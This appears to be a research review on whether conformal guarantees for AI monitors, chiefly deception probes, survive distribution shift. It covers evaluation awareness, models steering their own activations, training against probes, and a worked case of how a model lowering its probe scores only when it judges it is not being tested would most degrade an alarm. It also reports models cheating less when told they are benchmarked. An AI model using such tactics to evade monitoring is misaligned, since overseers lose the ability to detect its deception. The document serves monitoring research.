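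Wrong messages from peers lowered coverage to 74%, averaged over three runs with different messages. When the peers disagreed among themselves or all named the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%. In the first run, the wrong messages pushed 19.8% of cases out of coverage and brought 3.2% in, so coverage fell 16.6 points, from 90.1% to 73.5%. The shift in scores, measured by total variation distance, was therefore at least 0.166, more than the allowed error rate of 0.1. Calibrating to a stricter target could have absorbed a shift that large only by putting every answer in every set.

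Part of the coverage loss comes from sharing one threshold among models with very different score distributions. The shared threshold kept any answer with a probability of at least 0.04%, which made Llama 3.1 8B appear unaffected by pressure. At a 95% target, giving each model its own threshold restored coverage under pressure to 88–92%, so sharing caused most of the loss at that target. At a 90% target, coverage with separate thresholds was still only 61% for Qwen2.5 7B, 72% for Llama and 74% for Mistral 7B, though it was 90% for Gemma 2 9B.

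A model's confidence in the correct answer when answering alone did not predict how far it would fall under pressure. Gemma and Qwen both gave the correct answer an average probability of about 75% when alone, but under pressure the average fell to 60% for Gemma and 2% for Qwen.

The loss was also uneven across questions. For this analysis, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one predictor, whose coverage fell from 90% to 76%. Among the tenth of questions whose correct answers had originally scored just inside the threshold, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. Among the 30% of questions on which the predictor had been most confident of the correct answer, coverage fell by less than three percentage points. This is consistent with the crossing formula, since scores near the threshold need the smallest shift to cross it. The near-threshold group had only about 30 questions, so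 its figures are rough.

Hu and Su describe the 76% average as reassuring to someone monitoring the system. That seems too generous, since 76% is far below the promised 90%. The bigger problem is that operators need the correct answers to compute either figure, and they rarely have them in real use.

These scores are answer probabilities, so the result carries over to activation probes only by analogy. A probe's score comes from one direction in an earlier layer, and peer messages might change a model's answer without changing that score much. But there is evidence that context can move probe scores too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers. After certain role-play conversations, the probes scored non-factual answers above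 factual ones on questions related to the conversation, while their scores on general questions stayed roughly the same. The experiment used no conformal threshold, so it doesn't show how much coverage a calibrated probe would lose.

### Why reweighting does not help

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee under covariate shift by giving each calibration case the weight

w(x) = (probability of input x in use) / (probability of x in calibration)

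If half the calibration questions are about coding and half about medicine, but 80% of the questions in deployment are about coding, each coding question gets a weight of 1.6 and each medical question 0.4. To find the threshold, the developer sorts the nonconformity scores and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest score, until the sum reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new question, whose score counts as infinite.

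The proof adapts the rank argument. If we know the n+1 cases but not their order, the probability that any given case is the new one is proportional to its weight, instead of being equal for all cases. A weighted ranking therefore replaces the ordinary one.

In a test on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, Tibshirani and colleagues resampled the new cases to create a known covariate shift. Coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and the correct weights brought it back to 90.8%. Weighting also makes the threshold less stable, because unequal weights make the calibration set behave like a smaller one. By a common rule of thumb, 100 cases with the coding and medical weights above are equivalent to about 74 equally weighted ones.

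For text, the weights are hard to estimate because the space of possible prompts is large. If a new prompt differs greatly from the calibration prompts, its weight can dominate the total, and the prediction set then contains every answer. Lin and colleagues reduce both problems by converting prompts into shorter numerical summaries, training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones, and replacing the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this gave more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction when the subject changed.

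Weighting doesn't help in the peer experiment because the questions are the same in both conditions. Every weight equals 1, so the weighted threshold is the same as the ordinary one. Hu and Su checked this and got identical coverage with both.

Counting the peer messages as part of the input instead would turn the change into a covariate shift, but the weights exist only if every input seen in use could also have occurred in calibration, and calibration included no peer messages. Adding some to the calibration set would not be enough against an opponent. Hu and Su point out that whoever writes the messages can change them after seeing the developer's estimate, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

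With a probe, a developer might try treating the activations as the input. The probe is then a fixed function of the input, and the developer can observe how the activations have changed without labels. But reweighting still requires that a given activation vector is as likely as before to come from a deceptive response. That condition fails if the model now deceives while producing activations that used to accompany honesty, and reweighting would then count the new deceptive responses as honest.

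### Recalibrating under pressure

Calibrating on answers given under the same peer pressure works, because the calibration cases and the new cases are then exchangeable again. For the averaged predictor, coverage returned to 90.0%, and in the low-confidence group it rose from 47% to 84%. The minimum probability for including an answer fell from 10.3% to 0.9%, and the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

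Larger sets matter when a system uses them to decide whether to act. Hu and Su tested a rule under which the system acts on an answer if it is the only one in the set and otherwise passes the question to a human. The system acted by itself on 44.6% of questions with the original threshold and no pressure, and on 3.6% with the new threshold and pressure.

Pressure alone caused most of that drop, cutting the share to 9.2% with the original threshold still in place. Recalibration removed more than half of what was left and prevented some serious errors. On questions where the messages had changed the predictor's top answer from correct to wrong, the system acted on a wrong answer 12.1% of the time before recalibration and 2.6% afterwards.

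A developer could do the same for a deception probe by collecting labelled deceptive responses under the new conditions. If those responses get lower probe scores, the developer has to lower the alarm threshold, and more honest responses will set off the alarm. The developer also has to know which conditions to reproduce. Hu and Su argue that an operator who could tell which questions were under pressure would already have detected the attack and could discard those questions. Using the looser threshold for every question would remove the need to tell them apart, but it would produce larger prediction sets or more false alarms even when nothing is wrong.

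### A change of settings can do the same

Scores can also move without peers or an opponent. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only quantization and temperature, two settings that operators routinely adjust. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely answers. They compared 12 combinations of three quantization modes and four temperatures on eight models and four benchmarks.

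In the main test, the models ran at 4-bit precision and a low temperature. On MMLU-Pro, calibrating with the same settings gave an average coverage of 90.2%. Calibrating with one of the 11 other combinations of settings gave 63.9% on average, and 50.8% with the worst combination for each model. The trained models and the questions were the same throughout. A low temperature reduces the probability of answers other than the most likely one, so a correct answer among them can fall below a threshold set at a higher temperature.

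The effect of mismatched settings varied too much to correct with a fixed margin. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, average coverage with a mismatch was 82.7%. On DBpedia, where models sort short texts by topic, a mismatch raised Qwen2.5 7B's average coverage from 90.8% to 94.6%.

Only part of this applies to probes. Temperature is applied after the last layer, so it does not change the activations for a given text, although it does change which texts the model writes. Quantization changes the computation inside the network, so it can change a probe's score even when the text is identical.

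Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a simple repair, which is to calibrate separately for each combination of settings and use the loosest of the 12 thresholds. This guarantees coverage under all 12 combinations. For Mistral 7B on MMLU-Pro, it raised coverage from an average of 65% with mismatched settings to 93%, while the average set grew from 4.0 to 7.6 answers. An operator can list all the settings a system might run with, but would find it much harder to list all the ways a model might come to compute its activations differently.

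## Whether models can change what a probe reads

Apart from settings such as numerical precision, a language model's activations at a given token depend on the model's weights, the token itself and the text before it. A probe's score can therefore change in three ways. Training can change the weights, so the same text produces different activations. The model can write different text. Or the scored text can stay the same while an earlier part of the conversation, such as an instruction, changes how the model processes it.

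None of these routes requires the model to aim for a particular score, but a deliberate shift can reduce coverage more than an accidental one of the same size.

### Updates that change the weights

Developers often update a model after training its probe, usually for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. Each probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. With 12 kinds of update, six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 usable combinations.

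Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. After quantization, 0.8–3.3% of combinations had a large drop, depending on the type of quantization. After adapter fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, 43–54% had a large drop, and about one in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Probes for personal information had large drops most often, in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text.

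AUROC understates how much detection worsens at a strict alarm threshold. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

An update can spoil a probe by erasing the difference between, say, deceptive and honest responses from the activations, or by moving that difference to another direction. Suppose that *w* has length one and *b* is zero, that honest responses lie near the origin, and that a deceptive response lies 1.5 units along *w*, just above an alarm threshold of 1.3. If fine-tuning turns that response's activations 35° away from *w*, its score falls to 1.5 × cos 35°, or 1.23, and no alarm sounds. But the response is still 1.5 units from the honest ones, and a probe pointing in the new direction would detect it as well as the original probe did before fine-tuning.

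Duan's evidence suggests the signal had mostly moved. In a check on 42 combinations, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels.

1. Run the old and the updated model on the same unlabelled prompts and store both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map A that turns each updated activation vector a′ into approximately the old one.
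3. Apply the old probe to the mapped activations, so that the score is w·(Aa′) + b.

If A is linear, this score equals (Aᵀw)·a′ + b, which is the old probe with its direction adjusted to the changed representation. Of the 216 combinations in this test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as repair, which is a lenient criterion. But for personal information, the most fragile case, AUROC returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

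A map cannot restore a distinction that the updated activations have lost, and the fitting used no labels that could have supplied it. The repair therefore indicates that the updated activations still contained the signal. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on pairing the two models' activations correctly.

Duan adds that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but an old conformal threshold may still fail. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating them could not have raised it, and a test based on AUROC can't detect a wrong threshold.

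*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives an example in which the ranking stays good but the threshold shifts. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. Part of the turn was probably perpendicular to *w*, where it can't affect the score.

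The share of prompts above the threshold changed much more. At a fixed threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sound harmful when applied to the base models, and 38–68% when applied to the reasoning models. A developer who had set the threshold before the update to meet a false alarm rate on such prompts would have exceeded that rate afterwards, even though the probe still ranked prompts about as well as before.

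The two studies disagree less than their main results make it seem. Tsatsos's main test set was XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Duan's refusal probes, which used the same prompts, were the most stable of Duan's four kinds of probe. Tsatsos also picked layers where the classes separated well, whereas Duan averaged over six fixed depths.

Other kinds of training can do more damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model in the middle of its training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation reversed about half of that drift, and a more general linear correction reversed all of it. The paper also describes a collapse in which freshly trained probes lost accuracy too, so the information was gone and realignment couldn't restore it.

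The token position a probe reads also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that, after post-training, who wrote a text could be decoded about as well as before from the text's own tokens. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, it became harder to decode in four of six model families.

None of these changes was deliberate on the model's part. In their summary of earlier work in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning can also stop probes from reading a model correctly.

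### Writing different text

A model with frozen weights still produces different activations when it writes different text. One possible cause is response length. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes, which averaged activations over a response or used only those at its last token, became unreliable as responses grew longer during reinforcement learning.

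It is harder to test whether a model can raise or lower its scores on request. Several groups have borrowed a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which researchers show a person a number computed from their brain activity and the person tries to raise or lower it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The model sees up to 256 sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 depending on how far the model's activations for that sentence lie along a chosen direction. It then has to write a new sentence that matches one of the labels.

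Sentences written for label 1 lay further along the direction than sentences written for label 0, and the gap grew with the number of examples. The gap was largest for a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. Activations were also easier to control along directions where they vary a lot than along directions where they vary little.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that none of this requires access to activations. If the sentences labeled 1 are about helping people and those labeled 0 are about harming them, a model can continue the pattern by writing about kindness, as could anyone who reads the examples, and a sentence about kindness will produce activations along the moral direction.

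Baldelli and colleagues tested this objection with outside writers. In each session, a writer model produces one sentence per turn for 20 turns and tries to raise or lower a score computed from the activations of a subject model that processes the sentence. The writer sees the score after every turn. The writer and the subject can be the same model or different ones. If access to its own activations helps, a model should move its own score further than an equally skilled outside writer can.

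The experiment used 42 scores, most of them hard to guess from the text. One measures how sharply the activations change direction from token to token. Baldelli and colleagues rescaled each score so that the middle 98% of a reference set of ordinary sentences spans 100 points. They paired each session with a control session that had the same instructions but displayed random numbers as the scores. Subtracting the control result removes changes that come only from the instructions or from the conversation growing longer.

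Five models played both roles, giving 25 pairings. Baldelli and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the 20 pairings of different models:

effect ≈ average + skill of the writer + susceptibility of the subject

They then compared the formula's predictions with the five cases in which a model wrote for itself. Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, while the other three models moved theirs by at most a point. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. This supports Aoki and colleagues' objection. A writer can learn from the displayed scores which sentences raise them, without access to the activations behind them.

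A conformal threshold can fail even if the model has no such access. Feedback, a new prompt or a change in users might lead a model to phrase its deceptive answers in ways that score lower. The calibration responses then no longer represent the new ones, and the miss rate can exceed its bound. Only the inputs have changed, since the same text in the same context still gets the same score. The developer can at least read the new text, label it and recalibrate.

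### Processing the same text differently

A probe's score can also change when the scored text stays the same. Ji-An and colleagues asked for a label as before, but replaced the model's reply with a sentence from a dataset. The activations still shifted in the requested direction, though much less than when the model wrote its own reply, and hardly at all in early layers.

Aoki and colleagues think pattern matching could explain even this. A model that has seen the examples may prepare to write a moral sentence, and traces of that plan could show up in its activations on the sentence inserted instead. This possibility matters less for monitoring than for their question of whether models have special access to their own internal states, because a plan that shifts the score can also invalidate the threshold.

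In their own experiment, Aoki and colleagues removed the examples. The model repeats one sentence for 50 turns and sees a score after each turn. The score comes from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, and the model is not told what it measures. In some sessions one label earns a higher score, in others the opposite label does, and in a control condition the scores are random. If the model controls its activations, the probe's output should rise under one rule and fall under the other.

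Aoki and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, three datasets, five layers and two measures (the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence). After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant and in the expected direction in 45 of them. These included 24 of the 40 sentiment tests but only 8 of the 40 truth tests, and the effects on probe output were all smaller than half a standard deviation. They conclude that the models have no reliable control. That seems right, although 45 significant results are too many to be due to chance, so a weak, inconsistent effect probably exists.

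Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence test with ten open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at each of 30 turns, so the model wrote nothing. They measured control as

(real − random, when told to raise the score) − (real − random, when told to lower it)

where "real" and "random" are the scores of the sentence after real and random feedback. If real feedback pushes the score the same way under both instructions, that push cancels. This matters in practice, because two of the models drifted in this way.

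Three of the ten models showed an effect, of 1.8 points in Qwen3.5 27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, most of the effect appeared two thirds of the way through the network, with little at one third. One weakness of the design is that random scores fluctuate more than real ones, and Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that models react to this differently depending on the instruction.

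An effect of this size would weaken a conformal guarantee only slightly. If the scores of deceptive responses were normally distributed with the same spread as those of ordinary sentences, lowering all of them by two points would raise a 10% miss rate to about 11.7%.

The same researchers then replaced these scores with six monitors, including one for deception and one for false statements. They tested eight of the ten models on sentences that the monitor already flagged. Averaged over the monitors, no model learned to lower the score. Qwen3.5 27B could raise it, but only when the instructions did not explain what the score measured. Its scores under the two instructions then differed by about one point. Letting the models reason before each reply made the results noisier and had no lasting effect.

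Models have much more control when the instruction names what to represent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test in which a model copies a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 25 open models. They found a direction for each concept, such as bread, and measured how far the activations lay along it while the model copied a sentence about something else.

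Every model's activations moved towards the concept when the model was told to think about it. When the model was told not to think about it, the activations mostly stayed at the level seen with no instruction. Both instructions contain the word "bread", so the word's presence can't explain the difference. No model managed to confine the effect to a layer named in the instruction.

Baldelli and colleagues connect this to their own result because strengthening a signal was easier than weakening it in both experiments. Not thinking about bread while copying a sentence unrelated to it only requires leaving bread out. Lowering a deception score on a deceptive sentence would require weakening something the sentence itself evokes, which the models in the monitor experiment did not do.

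Unintended movement in the monitors' scores was far larger than controlled movement. Over a session, the scores for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. Repeating one sentence throughout a conversation is unusual, so ordinary use may cause less drift. Still, a developer who calibrates on the first reply in a conversation should not assume that the threshold holds for the twentieth.

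It is unclear how far these findings extend to more capable models. Baldelli and colleagues leave open the possibility that such models could have more control. Ji-An and colleagues saw larger effects in larger models, but Kowalski and colleagues found no clear relation between control and size across models of 4 to 744 billion parameters. The model with the most control in their study was Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that control increased during the training of two Olmo models, mostly before post-training, although no stage of training explicitly taught it.

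### Probe scores in training and selection

Developers can weaken their own probe by using its scores to shape the model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example. Suppose 10% of the training methods a developer might try produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass.

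If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another with a new method, a model that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose instead that the developer adds the test to the training objective, and that a small change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Training will then tend to find that change, so nearly every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will drop back to about 10%.

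Neither calculation depends on any model's goals. Training reinforces changes that lower the penalty, and moving the signal away from *w* lowers it just as well as changing the behaviour does.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) observed this in practice. When the researchers trained models to lower the score of a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. When they kept refitting the probe during training, harmful answers became less common and, in a separate experiment, honesty improved. New probes trained afterwards separated harmful from harmless responses, and honest from dishonest ones, about as well as in the original models. Training against probes therefore need not destroy the signal, but a low score from the probe used in training is poor evidence that the behaviour has gone.

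Running the probe on a separate model gives partial protection. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write useful practice tasks and rewards it using a probe that reads the activations of a frozen copy. The trained model can't raise its reward by shifting its own activations, because the probe never reads them, but it can still write text that happens to score well on the frozen copy.

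Selecting models by their scores is milder than training on the scores, but it also removes the test's independence. In the example with 1,000 models, the test detected 90% of the misaligned models before selection. The 90 misaligned models that remain are the ones it missed, so running it again on the chosen model gives no new information.

Choosing a model version by its number of alarms can also undermine an alarm calibrated to detect 90% of deceptive responses. Suppose a developer compares ten versions of a model, each of which gives 100 deceptive responses on a test set. The alarm catches 90 of them in nine versions, but only 40 in the tenth, where training happened to move the signal the alarm relies on. If false alarms are equally common in all ten, a developer who picks the version with the fewest alarms will pick the tenth. The alarm's average detection rate across the ten versions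 is 85%, but its rate on the version users get is 40%.

Real development usually falls between selection and training, because developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. The 50% figure is also optimistic. The post notes that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of alignment to 2%. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and that a developer's ability to measure alignment depends on which measures stay out of training.

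A conformal alarm requires some labelled responses to be kept out of both training and model selection. Recalibrating on new deceptive responses from the final version of the model restores the 90% detection guarantee for that version, even if earlier training moved the signal. The guarantee still assumes that the model produces deceptive responses and their activations in the same way during calibration as in use.

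## Models that can tell calibration from deployment

A model could break that assumption without a change to its weights. It could answer honestly when a prompt looks like a test and deceive only when the prompt seems to come from a real user, or it could deceive in both settings but phrase its lies differently. In either case, a developer who calibrates on test material learns little about the scores that deception will get in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two settings apart evaluation awareness.

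The damage this can do to a conformal guarantee has a limit, because a model can only react to what it reads.

### Activations depend only on the input

A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so its activations depend only on the text in front of it, including any tool results, stored notes and tokens it has already sampled. Let X be everything that reaches the model from outside, and let U be the random numbers that decide which tokens it samples. The probe score is then

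score = f(X, U)

where f is the same function in calibration and in deployment. From this it follows that the scores can differ between the two settings by no more than the inputs do.

1. Take any event about the score, such as "the score is below 1.3".
2. For a given input x, this event has some probability, which comes only from the randomness in U. It is the same in both settings, because f and the distribution of U are the same.
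3. The overall probability of the event can therefore differ only because some inputs are more common in one setting than in the other. That difference is at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

Since the loss of coverage is at most the distance between the scores, as shown earlier, we get

coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d(calibration inputs, deployment inputs)

In a longer conversation, user replies and tool outputs are also part of the input. If a simulated tool returns different results from the real one, it increases the distance between calibration and deployment inputs.

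Gao proves that activations contain no information beyond the text, so they can't reveal whether the developer will use a case for calibration unless the text does. If two prompts are identical, the model can't lie in one and be honest in the other except by chance.

A strategic model can still exploit differences between calibration and deployment inputs. It can also benefit if its weights, or notes that it keeps and rereads, change after calibration. Faulty labels can help it too, because the proof assumes that the developer knows which calibration cases were deceptive.

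If the developer draws the calibration cases at random from live traffic and labels them correctly, the input distributions are identical, so the distance between them is zero. The guarantee then holds whatever strategy the model uses. If the model produces deceptive responses with low scores, they will also appear in the calibration sample and lower the alarm threshold. The model could cause a flood of false alarms this way, but on average it could not get more than a share α of its deceptive responses past the alarm.

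### From recognising a test to missed deception

When the calibration cases come from somewhere else, the model's skill at telling the sources apart sets a minimum for the distance. Balanced accuracy, b, is the average of two shares: the calibration cases that the model correctly takes for tests, and the deployment cases that it correctly takes for real use. If E is the event that the model takes a case for a test, then

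b = ½ · [P(E in calibration) + 1 − P(E in deployment)]

Rearranging gives

P(E in calibration) − P(E in deployment) = 2b − 1

The total variation distance is therefore at least 2b − 1. With b = 0.75, the distance is at least 0.5, and a 90% coverage guarantee falls to 40% at best. With b = 0.95, the distance is at least 0.9, and no coverage is guaranteed. Another classifier might separate the sources better than this model does, in which case the true distance is larger and the 40% guarantee falls further.

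A model reaches these worst cases only if it acts on the cue in a particular way. For example, a model might classify 10% of deceptive calibration cases and 60% of deceptive deployment cases as deployment, which gives b = 0.75, and produce low-scoring deception whenever it does so. The low scores then make up exactly the 10% of deceptive calibration cases that the alarm may miss, so the threshold is just above them. In deployment, the alarm misses 60% of deceptive responses, so coverage is 40%.

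A model that is right 75% of the time in both settings has the same balanced accuracy but does less damage. It gives low scores to 25% of the calibration cases, so to keep misses at 10%, the threshold must be low enough to miss only two fifths of those low-scoring cases. The model gives low scores to 75% of the deployment cases, so the alarm misses 30% of all deployment cases and coverage is 70%. The most harmful policy is therefore for the model to lower its scores only when it is fairly sure that nobody is testing it.

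A model that recognises every test does not reduce coverage unless it acts on that knowledge and is able to lower its probe scores. In the neurofeedback experiments, models had little control over a probe's score when the text was fixed, but writing different text is an easier way to change the score.

For an alarm calibrated on deceptive responses, the argument must be redone for deceptive cases alone. The relevant distance is between the texts of deceptive cases in calibration and in deployment, with the response included in each text. The overall distance can be a very poor guide to it. Suppose 1% of cases are deceptive in both settings and the overall distance is 0.005. Even the best possible judge would then tell the two settings apart with a balanced accuracy of only 50.25%, which looks like guessing. But if the whole difference lies among the deceptive cases, the distance within that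 class is 0.5, and the best possible balanced accuracy there is 75%.

The reverse can also happen, where honest traffic looks nothing like the benchmark but the deceptive cases match it well. Random sampling from live traffic avoids the problem in both cases, because the deceptive cases in the sample are a random sample of those in use.

### How well current models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. Its 746 transcripts included 413 from evaluations and 333 from public records of real chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the interaction probably came from a test suite. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could fail with another. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for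 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

An AUROC also implies a minimum distance. If the distance is d, then at any cut-off the share of tests that a model correctly flags exceeds the share of real cases it wrongly flags by at most d. This keeps the AUROC at or below 1 − (1−d)²/2, so

d ≥ 1 − √(2 · (1 − AUROC))

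An AUROC of 0.76 means a distance of at least 0.31, and 0.89 means at least 0.53. If a developer calibrated on tests like these and deployed to traffic like this, a 90% guarantee would weaken to at most 59% in the first case and 37% in the second. These figures are for all transcripts together, not for deceptive ones alone.

Models' apparent ability to tell tests from deployment may depend partly on which model wrote the transcript, rather than on signs of testing. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a deployment transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every judging model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The effect remained when the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. The public transcripts are also only a proxy for any company's real traffic.

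Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it notices one unprompted. Developers usually estimate how often models notice by searching their written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which gives only a lower bound. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unasked in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

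Even this lower bound is high for some recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found remarks about being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Anthropic describes such remarks as significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

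### Whether models act on it

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that spoken awareness had little causal effect on how open reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%.

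A newer model reacted much more strongly in one small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The test used one task and one added sentence, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

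Anthropic's own audit also suggests that models can recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each one. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, these figures don't show how much the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

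None of these studies measured probe scores, and a change in behaviour need not make the alarm less reliable. If a model only deceives less often in tests, the bound on misses still holds, because calibration within the deceptive class does not depend on how common deception is. The bound may fail if the deceptive examples used for calibration differ in kind from deception in deployment. If a model is honest in every test, its developer has to produce deceptive examples another way, perhaps by instructing it to lie. Real conversations rarely contain such an instruction, so the resulting activations may differ from those of unprompted deception even if the model is not behaving strategically.

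### Benchmark formatting as a cue

Some of the evidence for evaluation awareness comes from probes that separate benchmark prompts from user prompts. Such a probe may only detect that benchmarks look like benchmarks. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of prompts, which crossed the purpose of a prompt with its format:

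| | Benchmark format | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks | opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test |
| Real use | user requests rewritten as test questions | ordinary user requests |

A probe trained in the usual way, to distinguish standard benchmark questions from ordinary requests, classified as evaluation 94.5% of the user requests rewritten in a rigid layout and none of the free-form test prompts. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

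Devbunova then trained a probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all of the free-form test prompts. This is weaker evidence for a general sense of being tested than it seems, because the probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same four sets and could have learned what each dataset looks like.

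The conformal guarantee is equally vulnerable whether the model recognises that it is being tested or only notices a list of answer options, since either cue separates the calibration inputs from the deployment inputs. A model that deceives only in free-form chats would evade a threshold calibrated on multiple-choice questions just as well as one that recognises tests. The finding matters more to a developer who wants to check whether a model has recognised the calibration cases, because a probe for evaluation awareness may be wrong.

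Donnelly and colleagues tested that kind of check by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt, which researchers otherwise lack. They then tried ten linear probes and two other families of methods for reading internal states, but none recovered the label reliably. All were built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant.

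The same model's ability to tell calibration from deployment depended heavily on the calibration material. With a system prompt that reminded it of its trained identity, the model added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU and to 14.8% of answers to real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats. These rates give a balanced accuracy of 92%, so a guarantee calibrated on MMLU would assure a level of only 5% on WildChat. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the sign to 5.0% of answers, a smaller share than on WildChat. Training had rewarded the model for adding the sign on benchmark prompts and omitting it on WildChat prompts, so an ordinary model might separate the two less sharply.

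### Curated prompts and real traffic

Thresholds can fail on real traffic even when no model or user is reacting to the monitor. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors, one of them a linear probe, that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The tests used four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

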